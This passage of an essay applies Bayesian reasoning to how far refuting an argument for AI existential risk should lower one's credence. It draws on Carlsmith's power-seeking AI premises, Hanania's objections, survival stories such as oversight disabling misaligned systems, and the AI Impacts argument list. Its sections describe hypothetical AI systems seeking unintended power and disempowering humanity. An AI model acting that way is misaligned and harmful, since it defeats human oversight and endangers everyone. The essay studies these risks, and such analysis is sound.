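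The factor should also reflect how much the argument adds to everything else the reader now knows. If a reader gave an argument a factor of 3 in 2015 and has since found separate evidence for the same point, the argument may now add almost nothing. Dividing by 3 would then remove some of the support that comes from the newer evidence.

If the refutation also rebuts the conclusion, the odds need a further factor below 1.

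A person whose credence never rose because of the argument has no reason to lower it when the argument is refuted, since the factor to divide by is 1. This applies to a sceptic who read the argument and was unimpressed, and to someone who was already worried for other reasons and thought the argument added nothing. A person who has already made the full reduction should not lower their credence again when the same argument is refuted a second time.

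### One bit for all the weak arguments

People rarely write down how many bits they have given to arguments for AI risk, but Logan Zoellner does so in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. He posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI risk seriously. Zoellner starts from the 13% chance that bettors on Manifold, a prediction market, gave to AI wiping out humanity before 2100. He then sorts the arguments he knows into two groups. The "bad" ones are long lists of claims, most of them without evidence, and he ignores them. The reasoning in the "weak" ones is that advanced AI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AI could therefore doom us. He gives these one bit in total because he sees most of them as rewordings of one another.

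This bit would raise 13% to 23%, not to 30% as the post says, because one bit doubles the odds from 13:87 to 26:87. Getting to 30% takes about one and a half bits. Zoellner also treats the result as an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody betting on Manifold had heard the weak arguments. If the bettors had already taken them into account, adding the bit would count the same support twice.

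Zoellner can use these figures to calculate in advance how much a refutation should lower his credence. If someone refuted every weak argument, the odds would halve and the credence would fall from 23% back to 13%. The credence wouldn't change if someone refuted the longest and most famous of the "bad" arguments, because Zoellner never gave that argument any weight.

Zoellner asked readers not to argue about the starting figure, but several did. One put it at about 50%, for lack of evidence either way, and said it was still the dominant factor in their final estimate. Others objected that a bet on human extinction can only pay out if humanity survives, which gives people a reason to bet against it whatever they think. They were disputing the fallback credence, which deserved the attention. The weak arguments' one bit of evidence raises 50% to 67%, so refuting them all would return the commenter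 to 50% and Zoellner to 13%. Both would lose the same amount of evidence, and their remaining disagreement would come entirely from their starting figures.

In the comments, Zoellner gives a reason to distrust long arguments. If an argument has ten steps and each is 75% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. This calculation is right if the steps are independent and the argument needs all of them. But as another commenter replied, many details in a long argument are explanations or illustrations that it could do without.

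Even when the multiplication is right, a 5% chance that the argument is sound doesn't mean a 5% chance that the conclusion is true. With the earlier figures of 42% and 12%, a ten-step argument with a 5% chance of being sound would leave the reader at just under 14%. The argument adds less than two points, so refuting it should take away only that much.

### Learning a fact of logic

This calculation assumes that a person can be unsure whether an argument is sound. Doubt about a factual premise fits the standard Bayesian theory of belief, but doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises conflicts with it.

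The theory requires a person's credences to be coherent, meaning that they never lead the person to accept bets that guarantee a loss. A truth of logic holds in every possible state of the world, so anyone less than certain of it would accept some bet against it and be sure to lose. A coherent person must therefore be certain of every truth of logic, including which arguments are valid. When A is a claim about validity, such a person's P(A) can only be zero or 100%, and they can learn nothing from a refutation. Garber found this absurd. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

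Philosophers call this issue the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein found that general relativity gives the right amount, and his confidence in the theory rose. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that the standard theory of updating seems to rule out such an increase. Astronomers were already certain of the shift, so its probability was 100% whether or not relativity was true, which gives it a Bayes factor of 1.

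Garber answered that Einstein had learned something new, namely that his theory entails the orbit. To allow for such discoveries, he proposed using probability theory as a "hand-held calculator" for one problem at a time, instead of as a complete system of belief that covers all of logic. Within a problem, a person can give "H entails E" any probability, as with any other sentence. The main requirement is that anyone certain of both H and "H entails E" must also be certain of E.

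He gives a numerical example in which E is already known:

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 30% | 10% |
| H is false | 10% | 50% |

The probability of H starts at 40%. If the person learns that H entails E, they drop the right-hand column, and the probability rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%. Garber was interested in this case, but on the same figures, the probability falls to 10 out of 60, or about 17%, if the person learns that H does not entail E. The chances of these two discoveries are 40% and 60%, and the average of 75% and 17% weighted by those chances is the original 40%. This is the basic formula again, with A as the claim that H entails E.

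Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, notes that Garber's result shows only that a person's credences can rise when they learn an entailment, not that they must. Someone who accepts Garber's theory may lower their credence when an argument fails, but they need another way to work out by how much.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, raises deeper objections. He takes one from Ellery Eells: Garber's reasoner must be certain of every simple tautology in the language, yet may doubt that H entails E even when that entailment has the same logical form as one of those tautologies. Howson calls this "selective blindness". He also thinks it bizarre that a theory of gravity should gain support from a fact of arithmetic. Physicists have always said that Mercury's orbit confirmed relativity, and Howson thinks they are right.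 Finding the entailment raised Einstein's confidence, but a drug could do that too without being evidence for the theory.

Howson's own solution is to compare how probable the orbit is under relativity and under the rival theory, as if we didn't already know about it. Relativity entails the orbit and the rival makes it very unlikely, so the Bayes factor is large. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) agrees that old evidence was never a real problem for Bayesians, but warns that people who shape a theory around facts they already know may overestimate how probable the theory makes those facts.

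On Howson's view, refuting an argument corrects a miscalculated Bayes factor, so the reader divides out the wrong factor and multiplies by the right one. This is good advice for a reader who accepts the refutation, but it is less helpful to one who thinks the refutation is 80% likely to be right, because an ideal reasoner would never be unsure about this. A reader who is unsure has to assign a probability to a question of logic. Garber's method allows this, though it is untidy.

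Arguments about AI are rarely strict deductions, so a version of Garber's idea that covers looser connections would be more useful. Hartmann and Fitelson offered one in 2015. They replace "H entails E" with "H adequately explains E", and also consider whether H's strongest rival explains E. They assume that H is more credible if it explains the evidence than if it does not, whether or not the rival explains it. They also assume that H is more credible if only H explains the evidence than if only the rival does, and at least as credible if both do as if neither does. These assumptions imply that learning that H explains the evidence must raise H's probability, whereas Garber showed only that it can.

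Kinney doubts that the assumptions hold when the explanation is only probabilistic. If doctors already know how often smokers and non-smokers get lung cancer, being told that smoking would explain a patient's cancer gives them no reason to think the patient smokes beyond what those frequencies already provide. Kinney then imagines a warehouse that catches fire the only time two materials are stored together. Here there are no frequencies to rely on, but it is unclear what justifies the assumptions. Catastrophe from advanced AI would also be unprecedented, so anyone who counts "this theory would explain what we see" as support needs a separate reason for doing so.

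Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, say that every proposed solution to the problem of old evidence has drawbacks and that none is considered definitive. They propose another, in which a hypothesis gains support as people become more confident that nothing else could explain the known evidence. On their account, a critic can weaken a hypothesis just by finding another explanation that works.

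### How strong an argument is for a particular person

Eva and Hartmann start from the slogan "argumentation is learning". A person learns an argument's premises, perhaps from a source they only partly trust, and changes their credences as little as possible to fit what they have learned. The argument's strength is the resulting rise in their credence in its conclusion. For the reader who went from 12% to 30%, that is 18 points, and a refutation they are certain of removes the same 18 points. Strength in this sense depends on both the argument and the listener. The same argument is weak for someone who started at 95%, even though they end up almost sure of the conclusion.

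An invalid argument can still strongly support its conclusion. Suppose the engineer in the bridge example reasons that rusted cables make a bridge creak, that this bridge creaks, and that its cables have therefore rusted. The inference is invalid because bridges also creak for other reasons. But if 20% of such bridges have rusted cables, and all of those creak while only 10% of the others do, then 71% of the bridges that creak have rusted cables. A critic who points out the invalid step has shown that the engineer can't be certain, but most of the support remains. A reader who treats an invalid argument as worthless will set the fallback credence far too low.

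If a valid argument makes a listener certain that A implies B and more confident of A, their credence in B must rise. With an invalid argument it may rise or fall, and the same is true of a valid argument if the listener is unsure that A implies B. Suppose a factory runs all night only when it is badly behind, so its orders ship on time 90% of the time normally but 10% of the time after an all-night shift. A manager argues that if the factory runs all night the order will ship on time, and that it is running all night. The customer had thought an all-night shift unlikely and was 82% confident that the order would ship on time. They now believe the factory is running all night, but the manager only persuades them to raise the chance of on-time shipping after an all-night shift from 10% to 30%, so their confidence falls to 30%. If they later learn that the factory is closed at night, their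 confidence should go up, even though one of the manager's premises has turned out to be false.

Some philosophers still prefer to judge arguments by classical logic (Tod 2026, *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*). Circular arguments are a problem for both classical logic and Bayesian measures. "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to believe anything. A Bayesian measure based on learning the premise doesn't solve the problem by itself, because anyone who learns that Lia is smart becomes certain that Lia is smart. An argument gives listeners a reason to believe its conclusion only if they have evidence for the premise apart from the conclusion. If an argument for AI risk rests on a premise that people accept only because they already expect catastrophe, it should not have raised their credence, and they should not lower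 it when the argument fails.

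## Recount the other ways the conclusion could be true

An "argument for AI risk" can describe a way catastrophe could happen or give a reason to believe that one will. When one argument fails, people often point out how many others are left, but that number means little until we know which kind they are counting.

The engineer's bridge could collapse because its cables have rusted, because a flood washes away a pier, or because an overloaded lorry crosses it. Each of these is a path, or a way the collapse could happen. Rust stains, creaking and a worrying inspection report are all evidence for a single claim, that the cables have rusted. Finding another rust stain adds to that evidence but doesn't add another path.

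To combine independent paths, multiply the chances that each one does not happen and subtract the result from 1:

P(at least one path) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

If each path has a 10% chance, the bridge has a 27.1% chance of collapsing. If the engineer then rules out a flood, the chance falls to 19%. It falls by 8.1 points rather than 10 because the bridge would have collapsed anyway in some of the cases with a flood.

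Suppose the engineer starts out 10% sure that the cables have rusted, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each of the three signs has a Bayes factor of 3, so it triples the odds. Together, the signs raise the odds to 27 to 9, or 75%. If the creaking turns out to come from a loose handrail, the odds fall to 9 to 9, or 50%. As with the traveller's clues at the airport, we can multiply the factors this way only if the signs are independent of one another once we know whether the cables have rusted.

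### Paths that share a premise

Paths to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, because most of them require AI to become very powerful. Suppose, with invented figures, that three paths all require the same premise, which is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, each path independently has a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe. Each path alone still has a 10% chance, as in the bridge example. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8³), or 24.4%.

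| | Independent paths | Paths with a shared premise |
|---|---|---|
| All three paths open | 27.1% | 24.4% |
| One path ruled out | 19% | 18% |
| Shared premise ruled out | does not apply | 0% |

The first two rows are nearly the same, so a reader who has seen only single paths refuted could easily believe that the paths are independent. Their dependence becomes clear when someone refutes the premise they share. Halving that premise's probability to 25% halves the total to 12.2%, and ruling it out reduces the total from these paths to zero, however many there are.

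The 18% figure holds only if the reason for ruling out the path had nothing to do with the shared premise. If the reader learned that the path will not happen but not why, they should also doubt the premise a little more. Its probability would fall to 44%, and the total to 16%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

A single path can also be a chain of steps that must all happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the best-known argument of this kind for AI risk and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The claim is narrower than the conclusion defined at the start, because it covers only catastrophes before 2070 in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have.

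| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
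| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's figures is about 5%. Halving any one of them halves the product to about 2.6%, but halving a figure takes more evidence when Carlsmith was surer of the premise. Moving the third premise from 40% to 20% takes about 1.4 bits of evidence, while moving the second from 80% to 40% takes about 2.6. A critic's evidence may also affect several premises. If it showed that testing reliably exposes power-seeking before deployment, for example, the third and fourth figures should probably both fall, and the total would fall by more than half.

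If a premise were false, this exact chain would have zero probability, but Carlsmith's overall probability would still be above zero. He calls the 5% a lower bound and would add "a percentage point or two" for cases of power-seeking that don't fit all six premises. For instance, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But Carlsmith says that learning that a premise was false would leave him "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century. He thus roughly indicates how probable he would find the conclusion if the argument failed, which defenders of an argument rarely do, and his estimate is low.

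Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. Combining low-end estimates for the premises gave about 1%, combining high-end ones gave about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the original total without any new argument. Since the premise estimates date from 2021, a reader today may want to start by changing the first, which is a forecast of AI progress. Raising only that one to 95% gives a total of 7.5%.

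### A chain of steps or a set of alternatives

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5% but thought the figure much too low (Soares 2021, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). They disagree partly about how many conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith's model requires six conditions to hold together, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause catastrophe.

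How an argument is divided into steps can settle the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. If catastrophe requires six things to happen, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If survival instead requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so whichever outcome they break into more steps tends to look unlikely. One commenter on Carlsmith's draft report pointed out that its 5% estimate meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence".

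Carlsmith had listed this problem among the biases of many-step estimates. Another bias he listed is that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. In the discussion of the draft, he added that refusing to break a claim into parts has a drawback too, because it can hide how many conditions the claim depends on.

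Engineers who study accidents can combine the two structures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes event trees, which start from one event and branch each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. Each route through the tree is a chain of steps, and different routes can end in the same accident. According to the paper, researchers who study catastrophic AI risk mostly deal with uncertainty by telling stories and comparing scenarios, and seldom give explicit probabilities.

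The paths to an AI catastrophe probably share some early steps and then diverge. Nearly all of them need AI that is powerful enough to do enormous harm, so Carlsmith is right that some steps are close to indispensable. Once such AI exists, catastrophe could come through power-seeking, misuse by people or reckless competition, so Soares is right that there are alternatives. Someone who accepts this picture should lower their credence a lot if a refutation removes a shared step, and only a little if it removes one of the alternatives. Two people who both put the total risk at 10% can therefore disagree about how much a refutation matters, because one thinks it removes a shared step and the other thinks it removes only one path.

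### Ten objections at 20% each

Sceptics can also multiply probabilities. The writer Richard Hanania argues in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* that critics of AI risk need only one correct objection. If there are ten objections and each has only a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Hanania then does this calculation for eight objections, using probabilities that he says he made up. He gives 35% each to AI research stagnating and to our misunderstanding what intelligence is, and 30% to alignment proving easy. He gives 25% each to intelligence having diminishing returns and to AI seeking power only if somebody programs it to. He gives 10% each to AI being benevolent, to its finding us useful enough to negotiate with, and to several AIs keeping one another in check. The chance that all eight are false is 12%, which Hanania takes as the chance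 that AI ends humanity.

The calculation is correct if the objections are independent and any one of them is enough to prevent catastrophe. Hanania doubts that they are independent. He notes that the objection about programming in power-seeking may be part of the one about easy alignment, and that the objection about diminishing returns to intelligence is close to the one about misunderstanding what intelligence is. Counting each pair once, at the higher of its two probabilities, raises the result from 12% to about 22%.

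The other assumption, that any one objection would prevent catastrophe if true, matters at least as much. Diminishing returns to intelligence would make a very capable AI less dangerous, but a million copies of an AI with a modest advantage might still be able to cause a catastrophe. If each of the eight objections, when true, prevented catastrophe only half the time, the chance of catastrophe would be 38%.

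Hanania admits that people can divide the objections however they like, and expects that listing every way of solving alignment would make the case for doom look weaker. It shouldn't if the original 30% for solving alignment was right, because three mutually exclusive ways at 10% each still add up to 30%. Dividing an objection changes the total only if the original figure left something out or the new figures count something twice.

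A reader commenting on the essay runs the calculation in the opposite direction. AI could kill us in many ways and only one has to work, so ten ways at 20% each would give an 89% chance of doom. The two calculations can't both be right, and neither is much use until somebody has checked for overlap. Sceptics also have to update when one of their objections fails. If Hanania became certain that AI research will not stagnate, his 12% estimate should rise to about 19%.

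### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, organise the whole question around survival. Their argument for catastrophe has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
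- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying us.

Catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is one in ten thousand. These figures cover a few thousand years. Survival here includes a future in which AI has political control and leaves people free in their private lives, but excludes near-extinction and a future in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. The figures can't be compared directly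 with Carlsmith's 5%, which covers less time and fewer kinds of catastrophe.

Under this approach, a sceptic who has refuted an argument for catastrophe still has to say which of the four survival stories they expect and why. Refuting a survival story should make catastrophe seem more likely. If each story is given a 50% chance, learning that there is no technical barrier would double the risk of catastrophe to 12.5%.

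Cappelen and colleagues argue that the stories face separate, structurally independent challenges. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, replies that the stories overlap. The best hope of controlling extremely powerful AI may be other AI, which would have to be aligned. Suppose half the ways that oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. If alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding, and the risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. Grossi adds that banning powerful AI is a crude form of oversight, and excluding bans as well raises the risk to 10.4%. Both figures depend on treating possibilities we know nothing about as equally likely, which Grossi admits is controversial.

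When any one of several paths is enough for catastrophe, a shared premise lowers the total probability of catastrophe, as in the fall from 27.1% to 24.4%, but when every safeguard has to fail, a shared weakness raises it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

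A list of survival stories can also be incomplete. In a commentary on the four stories, Leonard Dung points to a future with many powerful AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Leaving out a way to survive makes catastrophe look too likely, so survival stories give an upper bound on the risk. Arguments for catastrophe, such as Carlsmith's, leave out other ways to be destroyed, so they give a lower bound. Dung recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, they have made a mistake.

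In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the extra story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. A friend who stays away probably has a reason on the list. Grossi is less confident, because nobody knows how many stories are missing. Adding one "other" story with a 50% chance of success halves the risk to 3.1%. If we then learn that "other" consists of four separate stories and give each 50%, the risk drops to 0.4%, although we have learned almost nothing about AI.

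These bounds hold only if the estimates behind them are right, and Grossi's point about overlap shows how an intended upper bound can be too low. They are still useful after a refutation. For example, using invented figures, if a reader has two arguments for catastrophe that add 5% and 4% to the total, and survival stories that cap the risk at 20%, the reader's range is 9% to 20%. If a critic refutes the 5% argument, the lower bound falls to 4%. The upper bound stays at 20% unless the refutation also makes one of the survival stories more likely. Showing that one route to disaster doesn't work may not do that, but showing that alignment is easier than people thought should lower both bounds.

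### What ten arguments have in common

AI Impacts, a research group, has published a list of ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, with objections to each. The list is a convenient way to see which arguments might remain after one fails. The last column of the table contains a judgement of how each argument would fare if developers could reliably give AI systems the goals they intended.

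| Argument | Central idea | If AI has the intended goals |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents with goals that conflict with human welfare gain the power to achieve them | Fails |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have better ones | Mostly fails |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Weaker |
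| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Weaker |
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | Stands |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads the development of other dangerous technologies | Stands |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how trained systems work, so they may do great unintended harm | Mostly fails |
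| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition pushes everyone towards outcomes that nobody wants | Stands |
| Large impacts | Changes on a very large scale tend to bring large risks | Stands |
| Expert opinion | Median members of several expert groups give extinction or similar disempowerment about 0.4% to 5% | Depends on the experts' reasons |

Solving misalignment would therefore remove or weaken about half the list. But not all of the remaining arguments support the conclusion as defined at the start. In the human non-alignment argument, humans still choose the future, so the result could be terrible without extinction or a loss of human control.

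All of the ten arguments except the one from expert opinion share an even wider premise, that AI will have very large effects on the world. If AI stopped improving well before then, all nine would lose most of their force, and the experts would presumably change their minds too. The two arguments about loss of control also share the premise that a future humans don't steer will probably be bad for them. Arguments can also share an objection. In its objections to both the first and the third argument, AI Impacts points out that companies are more competent than individual people and have not taken control from them. A reader who finds that convincing should lower their confidence in both arguments.

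Some of the ten arguments are about how AI could cause a catastrophe, and others are evidence that it will. Catastrophic tools, for example, are a way people could be killed, while expert opinion is a reason to think that something else will kill them. If the other arguments on the list persuaded the experts, counting their opinion separately counts those arguments twice. The black box argument is also largely evidence, since it gives a reason to expect misaligned goals. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that the arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence, and that some describe the same route to the same catastrophe in different words.

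The problem came up again when readers were invited to vote on the arguments. One reader wanted to answer in odds. The organiser explained that readers were meant to give the probability of catastrophe they would assign after seeing only that argument, and decided against asking for likelihood ratios (Bayes factors) because the arguments are not conditionally independent. But these probabilities can't be combined either. If someone answers 10% for all ten arguments, the overall probability could be as low as 10%, if all ten describe the same danger, or as high as 65%, if they describe ten independent ones.

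### Many weak arguments or one strong one

Some people aren't troubled when an argument is refuted because they never relied on any single one. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, used to look for one fairly strong argument on each important question, including whether donors should support work on AI risk. His views kept swinging as new evidence came in. He noticed that people whose views held up better relied on many weak arguments that supported the same conclusion, and he decided to do the same.

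As an example, Sinick gives six arguments that students who choose a quantitative subject will earn more on average. Three of them are that graduates in these subjects do earn more, that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, and that employers take such a degree as a sign of intelligence. He also gives an objection to each argument, such as that the graduates might have earned more whatever they studied, or that hard courses can lower a student's grades. If each objection has a 50% chance of defeating its argument, and the objections are independent, the chance that all six arguments fail is about 1.6%. Sinick claims only about 90% confidence because the objections are partly connected, and the one about grades, for example, counts against two of the arguments.

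This approach does protect a belief against refutations. Suppose someone starts at even odds and hears six independent arguments, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 11.4, which raises the person's credence to 92%. If one argument fails, it drops only to 88%. Someone who reached 92% from even odds through a single argument would fall back to 50% if that argument failed. Both responses are correct, so a person who barely updates after a famous argument fails isn't necessarily stubborn.

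But this holds only if the arguments are independent. One comment in the discussion of Sinick's essay described an investor considering a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good, and impressive people are joining the field. In a bubble, the investor would see all four signs whether or not the start-up was any good, so together they are very weak evidence, and discovering the bubble undermines all four at once. Similarly, if the six arguments with a factor of 1.5 all repeat one underlying reason, the credence should have been 60%, and refuting that reason returns it to 50%.

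Another commenter preferred to compare the strongest argument on each side and ignore how many there are. People surrounded by supporters of a view will hear many weak arguments for it, and when somebody already likes a conclusion, weak arguments for it are easier to invent than strong ones. The same commenter gave the example of someone who knows little about nutrition, reads one book in favour of low-carbohydrate diets and comes away with a long list of arguments. Anything that casts doubt on the author casts doubt on the whole list. A list also doesn't show whether the conclusion needs every item or only one of them, so an objection to one item looks equally minor in either case.

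Ignoring weak arguments would throw away evidence, so it is better to group them by what they depend on and give each group one Bayes factor. For AI risk, that includes asking how the arguments reached the reader. Carlsmith says that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are "*heavily* selected for being concerned". Ten arguments from such a group may have a common source even if their premises differ.

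## Ask why this argument became the best known

Suppose a diner orders a restaurant's best-known dish and finds it bad. If the dish is well known because it is the best thing the kitchen makes, the diner should expect little from the rest of the menu. But the other dishes may be fine if this one is famous for being served flaming at the table.

When a famous argument for AI risk fails, what that shows about the arguments a reader has not yet examined depends on why it became famous. If it was the strongest argument and became famous for that reason, its failure suggests that there is no good argument for AI risk. Its failure is only weak evidence about the others if it became famous for being simple, vivid or early.

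### A model of fame and strength

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are five arguments for the conclusion and that at most one of them would survive close scrutiny. True claims tend to have better arguments, so the chance that one of the five would survive is 60% if the conclusion is true and 20% if it is false. The reader has not examined any of the arguments and initially gives the conclusion a 30% chance of being true.

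If the strongest argument always becomes the most famous, the famous one fails only when all five fail. The chance of that is 40% if the conclusion is true and 80% if it is false, so the Bayes factor is 0.5. This moves the odds from 3:7 to 3:14, and the reader's credence falls to 17.6%.

Now suppose that one of the five became famous by chance. Even if some argument survives, it has only a one in five chance of being the famous one. The famous argument therefore has a 12% chance of surviving if the conclusion is true and a 4% chance if it is false, so its chance of failing is 88% if the conclusion is true and 96% if it is false. The Bayes factor of a failure is 0.88/0.96, or about 0.92, and the reader's credence falls only to 28.2%.

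If the famous argument had survived, the odds would have tripled and the credence would have risen to 56%, whether the argument became famous because it was the strongest or by chance. But the reader should have given it a 32% chance of surviving if it was the strongest and only 6.4% if it became famous by chance. Its failure is less surprising in the second case, so it should lower the credence less.

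Real cases probably lie in between. Let q be the chance that the surviving argument, if there is one, is also the famous one. The Bayes factor of the famous argument's failure is then

BF = (1 − 0.6q) / (1 − 0.2q)

| Value of q | Bayes factor | Credence after the failure (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the strongest becomes famous) | 0.50 | 17.6% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 21.0% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 25.0% |
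| 20% (one of five, by chance) | 0.92 | 28.2% |
| 0% | 1 | 30.0% |

An argument can become famous because critics enjoy refuting it, which explains the bottom row. If critics always choose a bad argument, its failure is no evidence about the other arguments.

A reader who suspects that the argument became famous by chance can check the other four. If they fail in turn, the reader's credence falls from 28.2% to 26.1%, 23.8%, 21.0% and then 17.6%, which is where it would have fallen immediately if the famous argument had been the strongest. The drops grow from 2.1 points to 3.4 because each failure leaves fewer arguments that could still be good.

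The model is crude. For instance, several arguments might survive, and many survive in part. If the five arguments succeed or fail independently, and the chances that at least one survives are still 60% and 20%, the failure of one chosen at random lowers the reader's estimate to 27.2% instead of 28.2%. The choice of 60% and 20% matters much more. If a true conclusion had only a 30% chance of having a sound argument, against 20% for a false one, even the failure of the strongest argument would multiply the odds by 0.875, lowering the estimate to 27.3%.

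### Use the factor only once

The 17.6% in the first case is the reader's fallback credence, P(H given not-A), where A is the claim that the famous argument survives. If the reader estimated it properly, they already considered what the argument's failure would suggest about the other arguments. Halving the odds again would count that failure twice and lower the credence to 9.7%.

Readers who estimated the fallback credence by imagining that nobody ever made the argument left out this effect, because in that world nobody has learned that the best-known argument fails. An estimate of 14% made this way still needs the factor applied once, which lowers it to 13.0% if the argument became famous by chance and to 7.5% if it was the strongest.

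A reader who has already examined the other arguments doesn't need to guess their quality from the refutation of the famous one. The factor then applies only to arguments the reader hasn't seen.

### Filtered evidence

Other people choose much of the evidence we hear, and this affects which arguments become famous. In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" who makes the case for box B. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the foot of a sheet of paper. The arguer then lists above it all the signs in favour of box B, such as a blue stamp, and leaves out those in favour of box A.

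An arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything, if the buyer raises the odds for each sign as if they had come across it themselves. This works even if everything on the sheet is true and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have blue stamps.

Yudkowsky (2007) gives the solution in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. The listener should update on the fact that this speaker, with this way of choosing what to report, reported the sign. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at first. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The probability that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose those flips. Three possible ways of choosing give very different answers:

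| How the speaker chose | Bayes factor | Probability that the coin favours heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and reported whatever they showed | 8 | 89% |
| Reported three heads, and would have done so whenever there were at least three | 1.4 | 59% |
| Reported every head | 1/16 | 6% |

In the last case, the speaker's silence about the other seven flips shows that they were tails. There were therefore four more tails than heads, which is four bits of evidence against a bias towards heads.

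The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens the second door to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether to switch to the third door depends on that rule. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, the contestant should switch. If the host opens the second door whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, the contestant should stay.

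### What the arguer leaves out

A clever arguer can also lower a listener's belief by running out of points. Tom Breton, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, thought the listener should allow for the one-sided case in advance by starting with a lower credence in box B, then raise it with each point. Yudkowsky replied that the credence should start at 50%, rise with each point, and drop sharply at the word "Therefore", because the listener then learns that there are no more points.

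An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the arguer always has one, two or three points to make, with these probabilities:

| Number of points | Diamond in box B | Diamond in box A |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 60% |
| Two | 30% | 30% |
| Three | 60% | 10% |

The first point leaves the listener's credence in box B at 50%, since the arguer was bound to have one. If the arguer stops there, it falls to 14%. A second point raises it to 69%, but if the arguer then stops, it returns to 50%, even though the listener has heard two true statements in favour of box B. Only a third point makes box B the better bet, at 86%.

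Another commenter, g, supported Yudkowsky with a case in which lightning kills the arguer just after they announce that box B has the diamond. The listener should stay very close to 50%, because they have no reason to think the arguer was short of arguments. But g also noted that weak arguments can count against the claim before the arguer has finished. People usually present their best arguments first, so a string of weak ones at the beginning suggests that better ones are not coming.

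This inference only works if the arguer wants to win. A third commenter, Kingreaper, pointed out that the owner of box A might pay someone to argue badly for box B. A listener who doesn't know which side an arguer is on can't safely conclude anything from a weak argument. The same applies to arguments about AI risk that readers know only from critics, who have little reason to choose the version that is hardest to answer.

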